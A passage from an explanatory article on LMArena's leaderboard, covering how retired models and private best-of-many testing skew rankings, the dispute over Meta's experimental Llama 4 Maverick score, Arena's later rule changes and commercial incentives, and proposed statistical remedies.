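Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

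Retiring a model from the arena can distort the scores of the models that remain if the mix of prompts is changing. In one simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D retires before the second type becomes common, B keeps its early wins and avoids the later losses. Removing D halfway through changed the ranking. Reweighting battles by how often two models meet can't correct this, because the missing battles never took place. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly and has kept a public list of them since June 2025.

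### The two Mavericks

Meta's launch announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which placed it near the top of the leaderboard. Meta released the weights of a different version for download. In April 2025 LMArena acknowledged that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

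The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all older models.

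A fall of 30 places is too large to be due to chance. Voters preferred the experimental version's answers, and fresh votes on it would probably have confirmed the result. The problem was that people who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promised to update its rules.

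### What Arena has changed

Before the dispute, LMArena published the score of a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model could therefore appear on the leaderboard with the same votes that had led its developer to choose it. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began to label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025, it extended the label, now "preliminary", to every model tested anonymously before release, and changed the requirement from 2,000 new votes to "enough".

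The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) also address the Maverick problem. A company can have a model listed shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical and release it within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it has re-evaluated it.

The later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows private selection. Providers may test as many versions as capacity allows, receive the results privately, and withdraw any version. Once a public model's test has begun, however, the provider can't stop it or keep the score off the leaderboard. Readers still can't tell from a "preliminary" label how many versions the provider tested.

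### Incentives on both sides

Arena sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. It launched the service in September 2025, raised $150 million the following January, and reported annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026. This gives Arena a reason to be lenient, because a large customer might leave if Arena limited private testing or published embarrassing scores.

Paid evaluations began several months after the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised, so they can't explain those practices. Arena also has a strong reason to protect its reputation, since labs have little use for a ranking that nobody trusts. Outsiders can check some of its work because the ranking code is public. Arena promised in its 2025 policy to publish every vote used for the public leaderboard, but its current policy mentions only releasing "a fraction of the data".

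Cohere also has interests, since it competes with the largest labs and its models rank below theirs. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had submitted models to the arena and that this experience prompted the study. Their figures deserve the same scrutiny as Arena's, but their main argument about selection is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it.

Returning to fixed tests would not solve the problem. A company can also run ten versions on a fixed test and report the best result, and if the questions leak, a model can memorise the answers. The arena's new prompts and blind votes make memorisation much harder, but they don't prevent a company from learning what arena visitors like, and those tastes change more slowly than the prompts.

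### Remedies

New votes correct a score inflated by luck, but how quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. In the example of ten equal versions with 3,000 votes each, the winner's score is about 10 points too high. Pooling another 3,000 votes with the first would reduce the error to 5 points, and reducing it to 1 would take 27,000 new votes. Counting only votes cast after the winner is chosen removes the bias at once, but the confidence interval is wider until enough votes arrive. The policy doesn't require this, though in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

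Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently publish the scores of all tested versions. This would show how many attempts a high score took, but it would also reveal unreleased products to competitors. Companies might then test elsewhere, for instance on their own users or with a reward model trained on arena votes. As a compromise, Arena could publish the number of versions and the spread of their scores without naming the versions. If the scores had a standard deviation of 22 points and a standard error of 6.3, readers could work out that luck accounted for about 8% of the winner's lead over the average version (6.3² / 22²).

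They also propose a cap on private versions, for example three at a time. A limit on simultaneous tests wouldn't achieve much alone, because a company could test 27 versions in nine batches of three. Their stricter suggestion, a cap for each model launch, would prevent this if Arena could tell which versions belonged to which launch.

None of these measures detects whether a model has been tuned to the tastes of arena visitors. Detecting that requires held-out raters, whose votes the developer has never used for training or selection. They should also come from a different population, since a random half of Arena's visitors would share the tastes of the other half. Suppose a new version beats the old one by 40 points among arena visitors but by only 5 among nurses, teachers and accountants recruited elsewhere. The other 35 points reflect tastes particular to arena visitors. An 80% chance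 of detecting a difference that large would require about 1,500 votes from each group, a number that a company or an independent evaluator could afford to collect.

Machine-learning researchers normally keep the data for tuning a model separate from the data for testing it. An arena can't fully separate them by withholding prompts, because a provider has to receive a prompt for its model to answer it. But it can freeze the model and count only later battles. Some prompts recur month after month, so Arena would also have to exclude those the provider had already seen, including close rewordings.
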